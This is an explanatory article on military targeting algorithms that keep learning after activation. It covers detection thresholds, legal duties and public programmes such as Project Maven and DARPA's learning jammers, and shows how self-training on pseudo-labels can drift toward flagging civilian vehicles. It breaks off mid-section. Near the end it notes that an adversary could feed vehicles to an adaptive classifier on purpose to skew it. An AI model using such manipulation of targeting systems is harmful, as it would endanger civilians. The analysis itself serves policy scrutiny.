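# Military targeting algorithms that keep learning after activation: drift, uncontrolled data and growing bias

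## Targeting algorithms and what it means for them to keep learning

A targeting algorithm is software that detects, classifies or ranks possible military targets from sensor or intelligence data. It may be part of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it, or part of a decision support system, which recommends targets to people who then decide whether to attack. Armed forces and weapon developers increasingly want to build both on machine learning. With machine learning, engineers give a computer a large set of examples, and the computer derives its own rule for telling a tank from a tractor, rather than following one the engineers wrote.

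Learning usually ends before a system enters service, but it can continue afterwards, so that data from operations change the rule the system has learned. Such a system might treat an object as a target in its third month that it would have ignored in its first, or the reverse. Not every weapon that selects its own targets has this problem. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, air-defence weapons generally run on simple hand-written rules. Such rules do not change with use.

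### From an image to an output

Suppose a drone's camera photographs a truck on a road. The software receives the picture as a grid of numbers, called the input, which records the brightness and colour of each point. It runs these numbers through a long calculation whose result also depends on internal settings called parameters. An image classifier may have millions of them. The calculation and its parameters together are called the model. The model produces a score for the category "military truck", say 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

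Someone must choose a threshold before the score can trigger anything. With a threshold of 0.7, the output for this picture is "target", but with a threshold of 0.8 the same picture produces no output. The system flags an input $x$ when $f_\theta(x) \geq \tau$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\tau$ for the threshold.

A score of 0.74 does not necessarily mean a 74 per cent chance that the truck is military. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on an autonomous inspection system, reports that the onboard image model produced scores below 0.6 even for objects in plain view and good light, so the developers set the threshold at 0.12. In three baseline missions the system found 14 of the 17 objects the team had laid out, and in one of them it also marked rubble from a collapsed building as a human. A score of 0.3 counts as a detection on that system but might count as noise on another, so a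 threshold applies only to the model it was chosen for.

### Two kinds of error

Identifying an error requires the ground truth, meaning what the object really was, established independently of the model. A false positive, which radar engineers call a false alarm, is an object that the system flags although it is not a target. A false negative is a target that the system fails to flag.

Here is a made-up example. A road carries 1,000 trucks, 100 of them military and 900 civilian, and the model scores every one.

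| Threshold | Military trucks flagged | Military trucks missed (false negatives) | Civilian trucks flagged (false positives) | Civilian share of all flagged trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 finds 35 more military trucks but also flags 171 more civilian ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. The model scores some civilian trucks higher than some military ones, so no threshold can find every military truck without flagging any civilian ones. Real detectors have the same problem. *CT-CFAR* (2025), a paper on radar detection, describes a trade-off between sensitivity and false-alarm control. Engineers often plot this trade-off as a curve showing the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, as *Traditional and Recent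 Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) explains.

The last column of the table depends on the traffic as well as the model. If 9,900 civilian trucks used the road instead of 900, and the threshold stayed at 0.7, the system would still flag 5 per cent of them. It would then flag 495 civilian trucks and 80 military ones, so 86 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. Where targets are rare, a false-positive rate that looks modest in a test can mean that most of the outputs are wrong.

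One standard way to set the threshold starts from the false alarms that the user will tolerate. *Target Detection with Tightly-coupled Wideband Antenna Arrays* (2026) gives the calculation. Let $F_0(s)$ be the share of non-targets that score $s$ or lower, and $F_1(s)$ the same share for real targets. For a tolerated false-alarm probability $P_{FA}$, the threshold is

$$\tau = F_0^{-1}(1 - P_{FA}),$$

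and the probability of detecting a real target follows from it as $P_D = 1 - F_1(\tau)$. An engineer who will tolerate 5 per cent on the road above looks for the score that 95 per cent of civilian trucks do not exceed, arrives at 0.7, and has to accept that the system will find only 80 per cent of the military trucks.

All of this depends on $F_0$, the spread of scores among harmless objects, and the engineer knows $F_0$ only for the objects and conditions in the test data. *CT-CFAR* therefore distinguishes the preset false-alarm probability from the one measured later. The two can differ even if the algorithm does no learning. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a civilian study of laser-ranging sensors, checks whether a threshold chosen for one condition, such as nearby objects, still meets its error limit in another, such as distant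 objects.

### Training and use

Training sets the values of the model's parameters. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled "military truck", "civilian truck" and so on. A training program runs a picture through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then test the model on labelled pictures they held back from training, count the errors, and choose a threshold.

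Use is a separate stage. New pictures arrive without labels and the model only produces scores. If its parameters stay fixed throughout, it is a frozen model. A frozen model can still go wrong when the world moves away from the training data, for example when snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage; the name for such a change in the inputs is data drift. But the model itself stays put. Given the same picture it returns the same score in the first week and the fiftieth, and an investigator can load the version that was running on the day of an attack and try it again. (Whether the investigator can understand why it gave that score is another matter. Machine-learning models are often too opaque for that even when frozen.)

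Learning after activation removes the separation between training and use. The parameters start at $\theta_0$, the values that the testers examined, and new data move them to $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on. Developers may train new versions and send them back to the field, or the system may update itself during use without anyone approving each step. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the second possibility, "on-line" or "self-learning" systems whose model of a task changes over time. It treats an autonomous weapon that learns to identify targets in this way as hypothetical and does not report one in service.

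In the earlier example of a road with 900 civilian trucks and a threshold of 0.7, suppose an update raises the scores of trucks with canvas covers because the latest data contained many military trucks with them. Farmers also use canvas covers, so some civilian trucks will score higher too. If 10 per cent of civilian trucks now score above 0.7, false positives rise from 45 to 90 although nobody has changed the threshold. The update has replaced $F_0$ with a new distribution, but $\tau$ was set using the old one. An update could just as well lower the civilian scores and halve the false positives, and the hope of such improvements is the reason for wanting a system that keeps learning. It is hard to tell during an operation which of the two has happened, because the labels that developers used to measure how often the model was wrong are mostly missing.

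### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

Under the American definition, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on. To engage a target means to apply force to it. Diplomats at the United Nations have settled on a similar definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, and in September 2026 representatives of 128 countries agreed on a defining text (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In a session shortly before the adoption, the group's chair explained that the definition covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers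 built them for, according to an automatic UN transcript. The chair added that a weapon still meets the definition when people name a category of target, such as "military trucks", and the system picks the individual objects within it.

A decision support system does not itself use force. It often draws on more than camera images. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) mention the reported practice of nominating a person as a possible target because data on their daily movements and habits resemble data on existing suspects. They also find that autonomous weapons act only during a mission, whereas armed forces can use decision support earlier, to draw up and rank lists of targets, and afterwards, to assess the damage.

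In practice, the difference between them can be a single setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that a system must be classified by how people configure and command it in a given case.

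For a learning model, autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ mostly in how an error leads to harm. A false positive in an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack unless something stops it, while in a decision support system somebody must first believe it and act on it. That is a real safeguard, but automation bias weakens it because people tend to trust the output of an automated system over their own deliberation. Learning could weaken it further. An analyst who has worked with a system for months has a sense of when to doubt it, and an update can make that sense outdated without any sign on the screen. Decision support systems may also stay in service for years, while many autonomous munitions fly a single mission, so slower and less noticeable changes may well be more likely in decision support systems.

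### What the law asks of an attack

Three rules of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) matter most for targeting, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* sets them out in detail. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

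A false positive bears most directly on distinction. Even a perfect classifier would leave many legal questions open, because an object's legal status can change while its appearance does not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle may be a lawful target during the journey, but it becomes a civilian object again once the army returns it, even though its shape and heat signature are the same. A score for "military truck" also includes no information about who is standing beside the truck, and proportionality depends on that information. The ICRC concludes that people must make these judgements. For an autonomous weapon, they have to do so before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active.

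### The model in the test and the model in the attack

To meet that duty, the user must know how the weapon will respond to what it encounters, and that knowledge comes largely from testing. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing of these weapons and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from what the officials approved, and the armed services must test changes made after the initial operational tests. They must also arrange monitoring to detect when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more testing. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a stand-alone program that only draws up target lists may fall outside it.

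These safeguards suit systems that are updated in separate versions. A developer can hand over a new version, and testers can keep it unchanged for as long as they need. A system that adjusts its own parameters during use has no fixed version to test, and someone would have to decide when its many small changes add up to a substantial one. In the ICRC's view, a weapon needs a new legal review if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such a review for new weapons. The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that learn their targets during use.

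Learning after activation adds a second source of uncertainty to a targeting system. No test covers everything a weapon will meet, so commanders already accept some doubt about how a frozen model will perform in new surroundings, but the model in the field is still the one the testers examined. A learning model may have changed since the test, and how much uncertainty this adds depends on how far the model can move between examinations. Suppose testers found that 5 per cent of civilian trucks scored above the threshold. That rate applies to the parameters they tested, $\theta_0$. Six months later, the driver of a civilian truck is exposed to the error rate of whatever parameters are running that day, and nobody knows that rate unless somebody has measured it again.

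## Kinds of adaptation after activation and what is in use

How soon a measured error rate goes out of date depends on which parts of the system can change, and the model's parameters are only one of those parts. Many systems also compare each input with a store of reference examples, such as the radar signatures of known aircraft, and report only the categories that somebody has put on a target list. With $M$ for the stored examples and $L$ for the list, the rule from the previous section grows a little. The system flags an input $x$ as an object of category $c$ when

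$$f_\theta(x, c, M) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad c \in L.$$

A change to any one of $\theta$, $M$, $\tau$ and $L$ can turn a truck that the system ignored yesterday into a target today.

### What changes, who approves it and how fast

The parameters $\theta$ can change in two ways. In retraining and redeployment, developers release new versions, and $\theta$ stays fixed between releases. In on-board learning, the system changes its own $\theta$ during use, without a person approving each change.

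Updates can also spread across a fleet. A developer may send one new version to a thousand drones, or the drones may share what they have learned with one another. Either way, a drone starts to act on data from places it has never flown over, and a mistake in the update reaches every drone that installs it.

Changing thresholds, target lists or stored examples does not change $\theta$, so a system with a frozen model can still behave differently from one week to the next. In the truck example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 quadrupled the false positives without any learning. Such changes are at least easy to inspect afterwards, because a person can understand a threshold or a list by reading it, but not a million parameters.

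| Change | Who approves it | Time before it can affect an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining and redeployment | Developers, and whoever accepts the new version | From about a day to a year in the cases below |
| On-board learning | Nobody approves each change; somebody accepted the method beforehand | Seconds to hours, within the same mission |
| New threshold | Often a single operator | None |
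| New entry on a target list | Whoever has authority over the list | None once the entry is in |
| New stored example | An analyst, or nobody if the system adds examples itself | None once the example is in |
| Update shared across a fleet | Whoever approved the original update, if anyone did | As long as the update takes to arrive |

Requiring approval gives someone a chance to stop a bad change, and a delay before the change takes effect gives time to test it. A change can have one without the other. An operator who moves a threshold approves a change that takes effect at once, while an automated pipeline could in principle release a new version every three months without anyone looking at it. Approvers also differ in how much they know about the change. An operator knows roughly what a lower threshold will do, but an official who accepts a retrained model knows only what the tests have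 shown.

### Why armed forces want systems to change

Training data rarely match the place where a system is used. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to have software find objects in drone video, trained its first algorithms on thousands of hours of archived footage from the Middle East, but first used them in a region that looked different. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the programme, gave examples of possible differences, such as more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that were not in the archive. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers and contractors, recounts that soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. A sonar model trained over flat sand may mistake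 rocks for mines on other seabeds.

An enemy also changes things on purpose. Radars and radios used to take years to develop, so specialists could study them and prepare countermeasures in advance. Yiftach Eisenberg of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Defense News that this no longer works, because owners of digital equipment can reprogram it to use signals nobody has seen before. Camouflage could pose a similar problem. If an enemy discovers that a certain net hides trucks from a frozen model, the net will keep working until somebody changes the model.

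The argument also has a humanitarian side, because a model that mistakes palm trees for people remains dangerous until someone corrects it.

These are good reasons to update models quickly, but most of them are not reasons to update models without anyone's approval. Scrub and seabeds do not change during an attack, so people have days or weeks to retrain a model and test it. The case for on-board learning is stronger where a system cannot reach its developers, or where the enemy can change faster than people can respond, as when a radar switches its signal while an aircraft is approaching. Shanahan gave the possible loss of communications with the United States as a reason to run algorithms on the drones themselves, and the same reasoning would extend to learning there.

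### Project Maven in 2017 and 2018

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 and had algorithms in use by December. By then, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, according to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The first users were intelligence analysts who watched video from a small drone called ScanEagle. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. After about eight days, the team had refined the algorithm six times and the figure was about 80 per cent.

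In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Project Maven's deputy chief, described six retrainings in five days in Africa Command, where Maven had deployed its first algorithm (C4ISRNET, *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project*, 2018). This may well be the same trial that Government Executive reported, although Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East.

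Floyd also explained how the retraining worked. When analysts saw the software mark a palm tree as a person, for example, they pressed a button on their screen labelled "train AI", and the system saved the video frames from just before and after that moment. People outside the theatre of operations, some of them airmen waiting for their security clearances, then relabelled the frames. The developer retrained the algorithm on the new labels and sent it back to the field. Floyd said the whole loop took about a day or even less. It probably helped that the software ran on the computers that received the video, so new versions did not have to be installed on the drones.

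This is very fast retraining and redeployment. People chose the examples, labelled them and released the result. But Floyd mentioned no separate approval between the developer and the field, and a one-day loop leaves little time to check whether a version that no longer confuses palm trees with people now confuses other things.

The rise from 60 to 80 per cent should also be treated with some caution, because the figures come from the officials who ran the project and "correct" could mean several things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that gives a much less flattering account of Maven. According to Manson, special operators in Somalia, where the software was first deployed, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

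Both accounts could be true. As with the trucks, a system can correctly identify 80 per cent of the objects in view and still be wrong in most of its detections if it also puts boxes around many bushes. An improvement at one site after a week of retraining on that site's footage is also weak evidence of how well the new version would work elsewhere.

Maven's users could also change the system without retraining it. Floyd described a slider for the confidence threshold. One operator might see only objects the algorithm rated at 80 per cent or higher, while another might go down to 20 per cent to catch things that people would miss. He also wanted operators to be able to choose among algorithms made for different regions. Switching algorithms replaces every parameter at once, but each one can be a frozen, already tested model.

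### Maven in 2025 and 2026

The name Maven now covers two related products. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, runs NGA Maven, whose vision models detect objects in imagery. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which puts those detections on a map with other intelligence and takes users through the steps from finding a target to ordering a strike. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

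A change to a Maven model can reach many users and systems. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, counted 20,000 active users across all the armed services and combatant commands, working through more than 35 software tools. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users a year later, but it extrapolates from Palantir's own claim about growth. The NGA also plans to give vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. A model first used for decision support could then end up steering a vehicle, and updates to the model could also be installed on that vehicle.

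How often the models change is much less clear than it was in 2018. The fullest public account is still Probasco's, from interviews in 2023 and early 2024. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to match military exercises. The cycle covered the whole Maven Smart System, including its screens and workflow, so vision models may have changed more often. Soldiers could also switch off an algorithm when they noticed its accuracy had dropped.

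More recent statements are general. ExecutiveGov reports that an NGA official spoke of continuous work to improve the models' accuracy, and the agency aims to increase feedback from analysts to models. Users of the Maven Smart System can confirm or reject the labels the software proposes. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said that it takes humans to train the machine. All of this is consistent with retraining and redeployment, and none of it suggests that the models update during use. Nobody has published how often new versions are released.

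The NGA now has a more formal approval step. It has begun to accredit vision models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes this as the agency's first attempt at standards for the whole community. In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit models in a campaign that ran to 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the process takes 90 days.

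A ninety-day accreditation process is hard to reconcile with a one-day retraining loop. If every retrained version had to go through the full process, Maven could no longer update at the speed Floyd described. If only the original version has to, the accredited model may soon no longer be the one in use. A shorter check for small updates would be an obvious compromise, but public descriptions of the programme do not make clear which rule applies.

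### Project AMMO and the search for mines

The US Navy looks for mines with unmanned underwater vehicles, whose onboard software picks out suspicious shapes in the sensor data. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, ran Project AMMO to update that software faster. Five companies began building tools for the project in 2022. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy gathered sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. According to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, the Defense Innovation Unit says the project cut the time an update takes by 97 per cent.

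Domino Data Lab (2024), a vendor and one of the five companies, gives more specific numbers. It claims that the time to put a model on the vehicles fell from six months to two weeks, and the time to retrain one from twelve months to two weeks. The official figure, a 97 per cent cut, would reduce six months to five or six days, so the official and commercial figures probably measure different things, or different runs. In both cases, the time fell from months to days or weeks.

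In 2026 the Navy signed a contract with Domino worth up to $99.7 million for software of this kind, intended for use against Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief executive, Thomas Robinson, said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Hormuz in a week rather than a year. This is a vendor's forecast about a hypothetical move. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, which relays a Reuters report on the contract, adds that operators should be able to identify failures and send out corrections during operations, without waiting for a laboratory to train a new model. This would shorten the delay and move some of the approval from developers to operators, but a person would still decide to send each correction.

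In the process that the Navy and its vendors describe for AMMO, the vehicles bring back recordings, people on shore use them to make a new model, and the vehicles go out again with that model frozen. The Defense Innovation Unit's director, Doug Beck, said that when the vessels came back, the Navy needed to update their software "based on what they just learned", which can easily be misread as describing on-board learning.

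The stakes also differ from Maven's. In mine-hunting, a false positive usually means that the Navy spends time inspecting a rock, while a false negative can sink a ship. Fast updates to mine-hunting software therefore pose comparatively little risk to civilians, and their record there does not show how safe they would be in software that looks for people or trucks.

### ARC and BLADE, the jammers that learn in flight

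Two DARPA programmes come much closer to on-board learning. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) was for aircraft facing unknown radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) was for jamming unknown radio communications. A conventional jammer identifies a radar and looks up the countermeasure that specialists have prepared for it, so it has no prepared countermeasure for a radar that is not in its library.

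DARPA set out four things that ARC technology should do in the field, in real time:

1. Isolate the unknown radar's signal from other hostile, friendly and neutral signals.
2. Work out what threat the radar poses.
3. Generate and transmit a jamming signal.
4. Check from the radar's observable behaviour whether the jamming worked.

DARPA's *BLADE*, the agency's page on the other programme, describes much the same loop for radio links and lists the programme as complete.

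Josh Niedzwiecki of BAE Systems, one of the companies that worked on ARC, described such a loop to Defense News. His example was a system that protects an aircraft's own radio links from jamming. The system measures the power, frequency and bandwidth of surrounding signals, and an optimization algorithm picks the technique that has worked best against similar signals. If the aircraft's equipment then functions properly, the system keeps that result for the next encounter. In a flight test of BLADE, engineers gave the jammer almost no advance information about the communications systems it had to defeat. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, called the test a success but declined to give a success rate or name the service that would take over the technology. At the time, ARC was due to have a flight demonstration in 2018.

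ARC and BLADE belong with on-board learning on both questions, because nobody approves each new countermeasure and it takes effect within the mission. It is less certain which part of the system changes. A jammer that records which technique beat which signal adds to its stored examples $M$, while one that adjusts the algorithm choosing the technique changes $\theta$. Niedzwiecki's description fits either. The distinction may not matter much to a commander, since either way the jammer's behaviour changes just as quickly and without anyone's approval.

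Jamming is very different from a missile strike, though. It blinds or confuses equipment, usually only while the signal lasts, and it is debatable whether this counts as applying force to a target. It can still harm civilians, for example if it disrupts the radar that guides airliners.

A jammer also gets feedback that a missile does not. When a radar loses track of the aircraft, the jamming system can detect that its technique worked and learn from it. After a missile destroys a truck, the software cannot determine from the wreckage whether the truck was military, so a learning weapon would need another source of ground truth.

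Even the jammer's feedback shows only whether the jamming worked, which is the fourth step in DARPA's list, and not whether the radar was hostile, which the system had to decide earlier. If the system mistook a neutral radar for an enemy one and jammed it, it would record a success. ARC and BLADE are therefore evidence that the Pentagon has paid for systems that learn during a mission how to act on a target, but not that anyone has built a weapon that learns during a mission what a target is.

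### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Small attack drones with on-board recognition software are now common in the war in Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes one of them, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and selects a target on a screen. Once the drone locks on, the pilot lets go of the controls and the on-board computer flies the last 500 metres. Its neural network draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

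Another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, leaves more to the software. Operators launch it towards an area that may be more than 100 miles away, where it finds and tracks targets by itself, Teslova (2026) reports for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

Both descriptions place the training before the flight, and neither mentions learning during it. The recognition models are probably frozen in the air, with developers releasing new versions as more footage comes in, which Ukraine collects on a large scale. This is an inference, but practical constraints support it. A drone that explodes on its target loses whatever it has learned unless it can transmit the result first, and jamming often prevents this. It also flies for a short time on a small computer, with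 nobody on board to tell it which of its guesses were right. Developers who have footage from thousands of flights can improve the model much more easily.

One kind of in-flight change is still quite plausible. A drone following a car has to keep recognising it as the car turns and fills more of the picture, and many tracking programs do this by updating their stored image of the object every few frames. This changes $M$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. It cannot teach the drone a new category of target, but if the car passes behind a bus, the stored image may come to include part of the bus, and the drone may follow the wrong vehicle. Whether the Lupynis or the Hornet updates its image this way is not public.

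Much less is public about the Russian side. NPR confirms that Russia also uses AI-enabled drones, and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the company that makes the Lupynis, said the Russians use "the very same technologies". If he is right, their models probably do not change in flight either, for the same practical reasons. But he is a competitor describing an enemy's equipment, and he was not talking about updates.

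### How far secrecy limits the answer

No public evidence shows a weapon that retrains its own target recognition during an attack, but for several of these programmes very little of the evidence would be public even if such a weapon existed. Maven has for years been exempt from American reporters' requests for government records, and its budget is secret, as Kraus notes. When the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme, it promised rigorous testing standards in a memo. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson then declined to answer questions about the transition, citing operational security. DARPA and its contractors also prefer not to disclose how their learning jammers work, and the Air Force has classified the details of its electronic warfare plans.

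In some cases, the lack of public reports of a model that rewrites itself is still some evidence that none is in use. Officials and companies like to advertise how fast they can update a model, and they cite a day for Maven and a week or two for mine-hunting, with people involved in each update. A self-rewriting model would also be hard to hide in a system with tens of thousands of users and dozens of contractors, so the evidence that Maven does not use one is fairly good. The evidence is much weaker for a classified munition that a few people built and that flies only once.

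Observing such a weapon in use would also do little to show whether it is still learning, because two strikes on similar trucks look the same from the ground whether or not its parameters changed between them. Investigators who recovered a crashed drone's memory would need a copy of the model loaded before take-off to compare it with, and probably only the operators or the manufacturer would have one.

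## How repeated updates change what the system treats as a target

### Data drift and model drift

A targeting algorithm can start to flag different vehicles because the world has changed (data drift) or because its own updates have changed it (model drift). Running the same stored pictures through the old and new versions distinguishes the two, because any difference in the scores must come from model drift.

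Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) uses "model drift" for the loss of accuracy in a model that nobody retrains, for example after an army changes its uniforms. The cause is data drift, however, because the model itself has not changed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, distinguishes "input data drift" from the "internal drift" of algorithms designed to learn.

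The right response to data drift depends on what has changed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common each category is, while the members of each category still look the same. The 9,000 extra civilian trucks in the earlier road example caused a label shift. Snow is a different kind of drift because it changes what the trucks look like.

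An update designed to adjust for snow can cause errors when only the mix of vehicles has changed. Many adaptation methods rescale the model's internal values so that every new batch of images has a standard average and spread. If a military convoy has left and only civilian trucks remain, the rescaling can spread out the trucks' scores until the model classifies some of them as military.

### The update rule

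Neural networks generally learn by small steps of the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; x_t).$$

The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the output is bad. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The update subtracts the gradient, so each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

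In the field there are usually no labels to compare the scores with, so the system has to calculate its loss from the images alone. Test-time adaptation methods do this, mostly by using pseudo-labels or by pushing the model towards confident predictions.

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, which the update treats as the correct answer. The truck that scored 0.74 cleared the threshold of 0.7, so its pseudo-label is "military". If the score works as a probability $p$, a common loss for that label is $-\ln p$, which is 0.30 here. An update that raises the score to 0.78 lowers the loss to 0.25. If the truck was in fact civilian, a correct label would have made the loss $-\ln(1 - 0.74)$, or 1.35, and pushed the score down. With the pseudo-label, the measured loss improves as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

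Pressure towards confidence does without labels altogether. The loss is the entropy of the prediction,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to category $c$. With two categories, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.57 at 0.74 and 0.33 at 0.9. Tent, a method on which many later ones build, takes steps that lower it. As Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, explain, this makes the model steadily more confident in its prediction for every picture. A confident wrong answer lowers the entropy just as much as a confident right one.

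It may seem surprising that learning from one's own guesses could ever help, but it often does. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each update into two parts:

$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n.$$

Here $d_n$ is the step that correct labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. As long as most predictions are right, $d_n$ can outweigh $\epsilon_n$ and the model adjusts to the snow. But the updated model also produces the next pseudo-labels. If the errors have made it worse, $\epsilon_{n+1}$ tends to be larger than $\epsilon_n$.

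### Ten civilian trucks

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a system gives each vehicle a score and stores the average score of each category, 10 for military vehicles and 0 for civilian ones. The threshold is midway between the averages, at 5. Whenever the system classes a vehicle as military, it moves the military average a tenth of the way towards that vehicle's score.

Now some civilian trucks arrive that happen to score 6. The system classes each of them as military and updates. It classes nothing as civilian in the meantime, so the civilian average stays at 0. After $n$ trucks the military average and the threshold are

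$$m_n = 6 + 4 \times 0.9^n, \qquad \tau_n = \frac{m_n}{2} = 3 + 2 \times 0.9^n.$$

| Civilian trucks seen | Military average | Threshold | Would a vehicle scoring 4 be flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | No |
| 1 | 9.6 | 4.8 | No |
| 3 | 8.9 | 4.5 | No |
| 7 | 7.9 | 3.96 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.7 | Yes |

The system already misidentified the trucks scoring 6 as targets. After seven of those trucks, it also misidentifies civilian vehicles scoring 4, even though no single update moved the threshold by more than 0.2. It used to pass these vehicles correctly, and they may never have been on that road before.

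If only trucks scoring 6 arrive, the threshold levels off just above 3. But vehicles scoring 4 now count as military too, and they pull the average down further. If ten of them arrived after the first ten trucks, the threshold would fall to about 2.6.

Real military vehicles counteract this drift. If half of the flagged vehicles are military ones scoring 10 and the other half are trucks scoring 6, the average stays around 8 and the threshold around 4. The threshold can also drift upwards. If the system initially classifies military vehicles that score 4 as civilian, they raise the civilian average and push the threshold up towards 7. The system then begins to miss targets it used to find.

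Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyse essentially this rule, in which the average of the predicted category moves and the other stays put. Their model has two bell-shaped clusters of scores, and they deliberately flip some labels so that a share $\epsilon_t$ of the objects assigned to one category really belongs to the other. Write $D$ for the original distance between the two averages and $d_{t-1}$ for the distance that still separates the moving average from the true average of the other category. In expectation, the gap keeps shrinking whenever

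$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{D}.$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of the way that the average has already moved. Once it has moved a quarter of the way, more than 25 per cent of the assigned objects must be wrong for this condition to hold. A constant share of errors therefore shifts the average to a new position and leaves it there. The share has to keep growing for a complete collapse, in which one category absorbs everything. The mathematics shows what happens if the share does grow, but not how often real data would produce such errors, because Hoang and colleagues imposed the errors themselves.

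An enemy who knew the rule could also send the ten trucks on purpose. Feldman, Dant and Massey argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) that a more adaptable classifier is easier to manipulate.

### Forgetting, and new errors behind a better average

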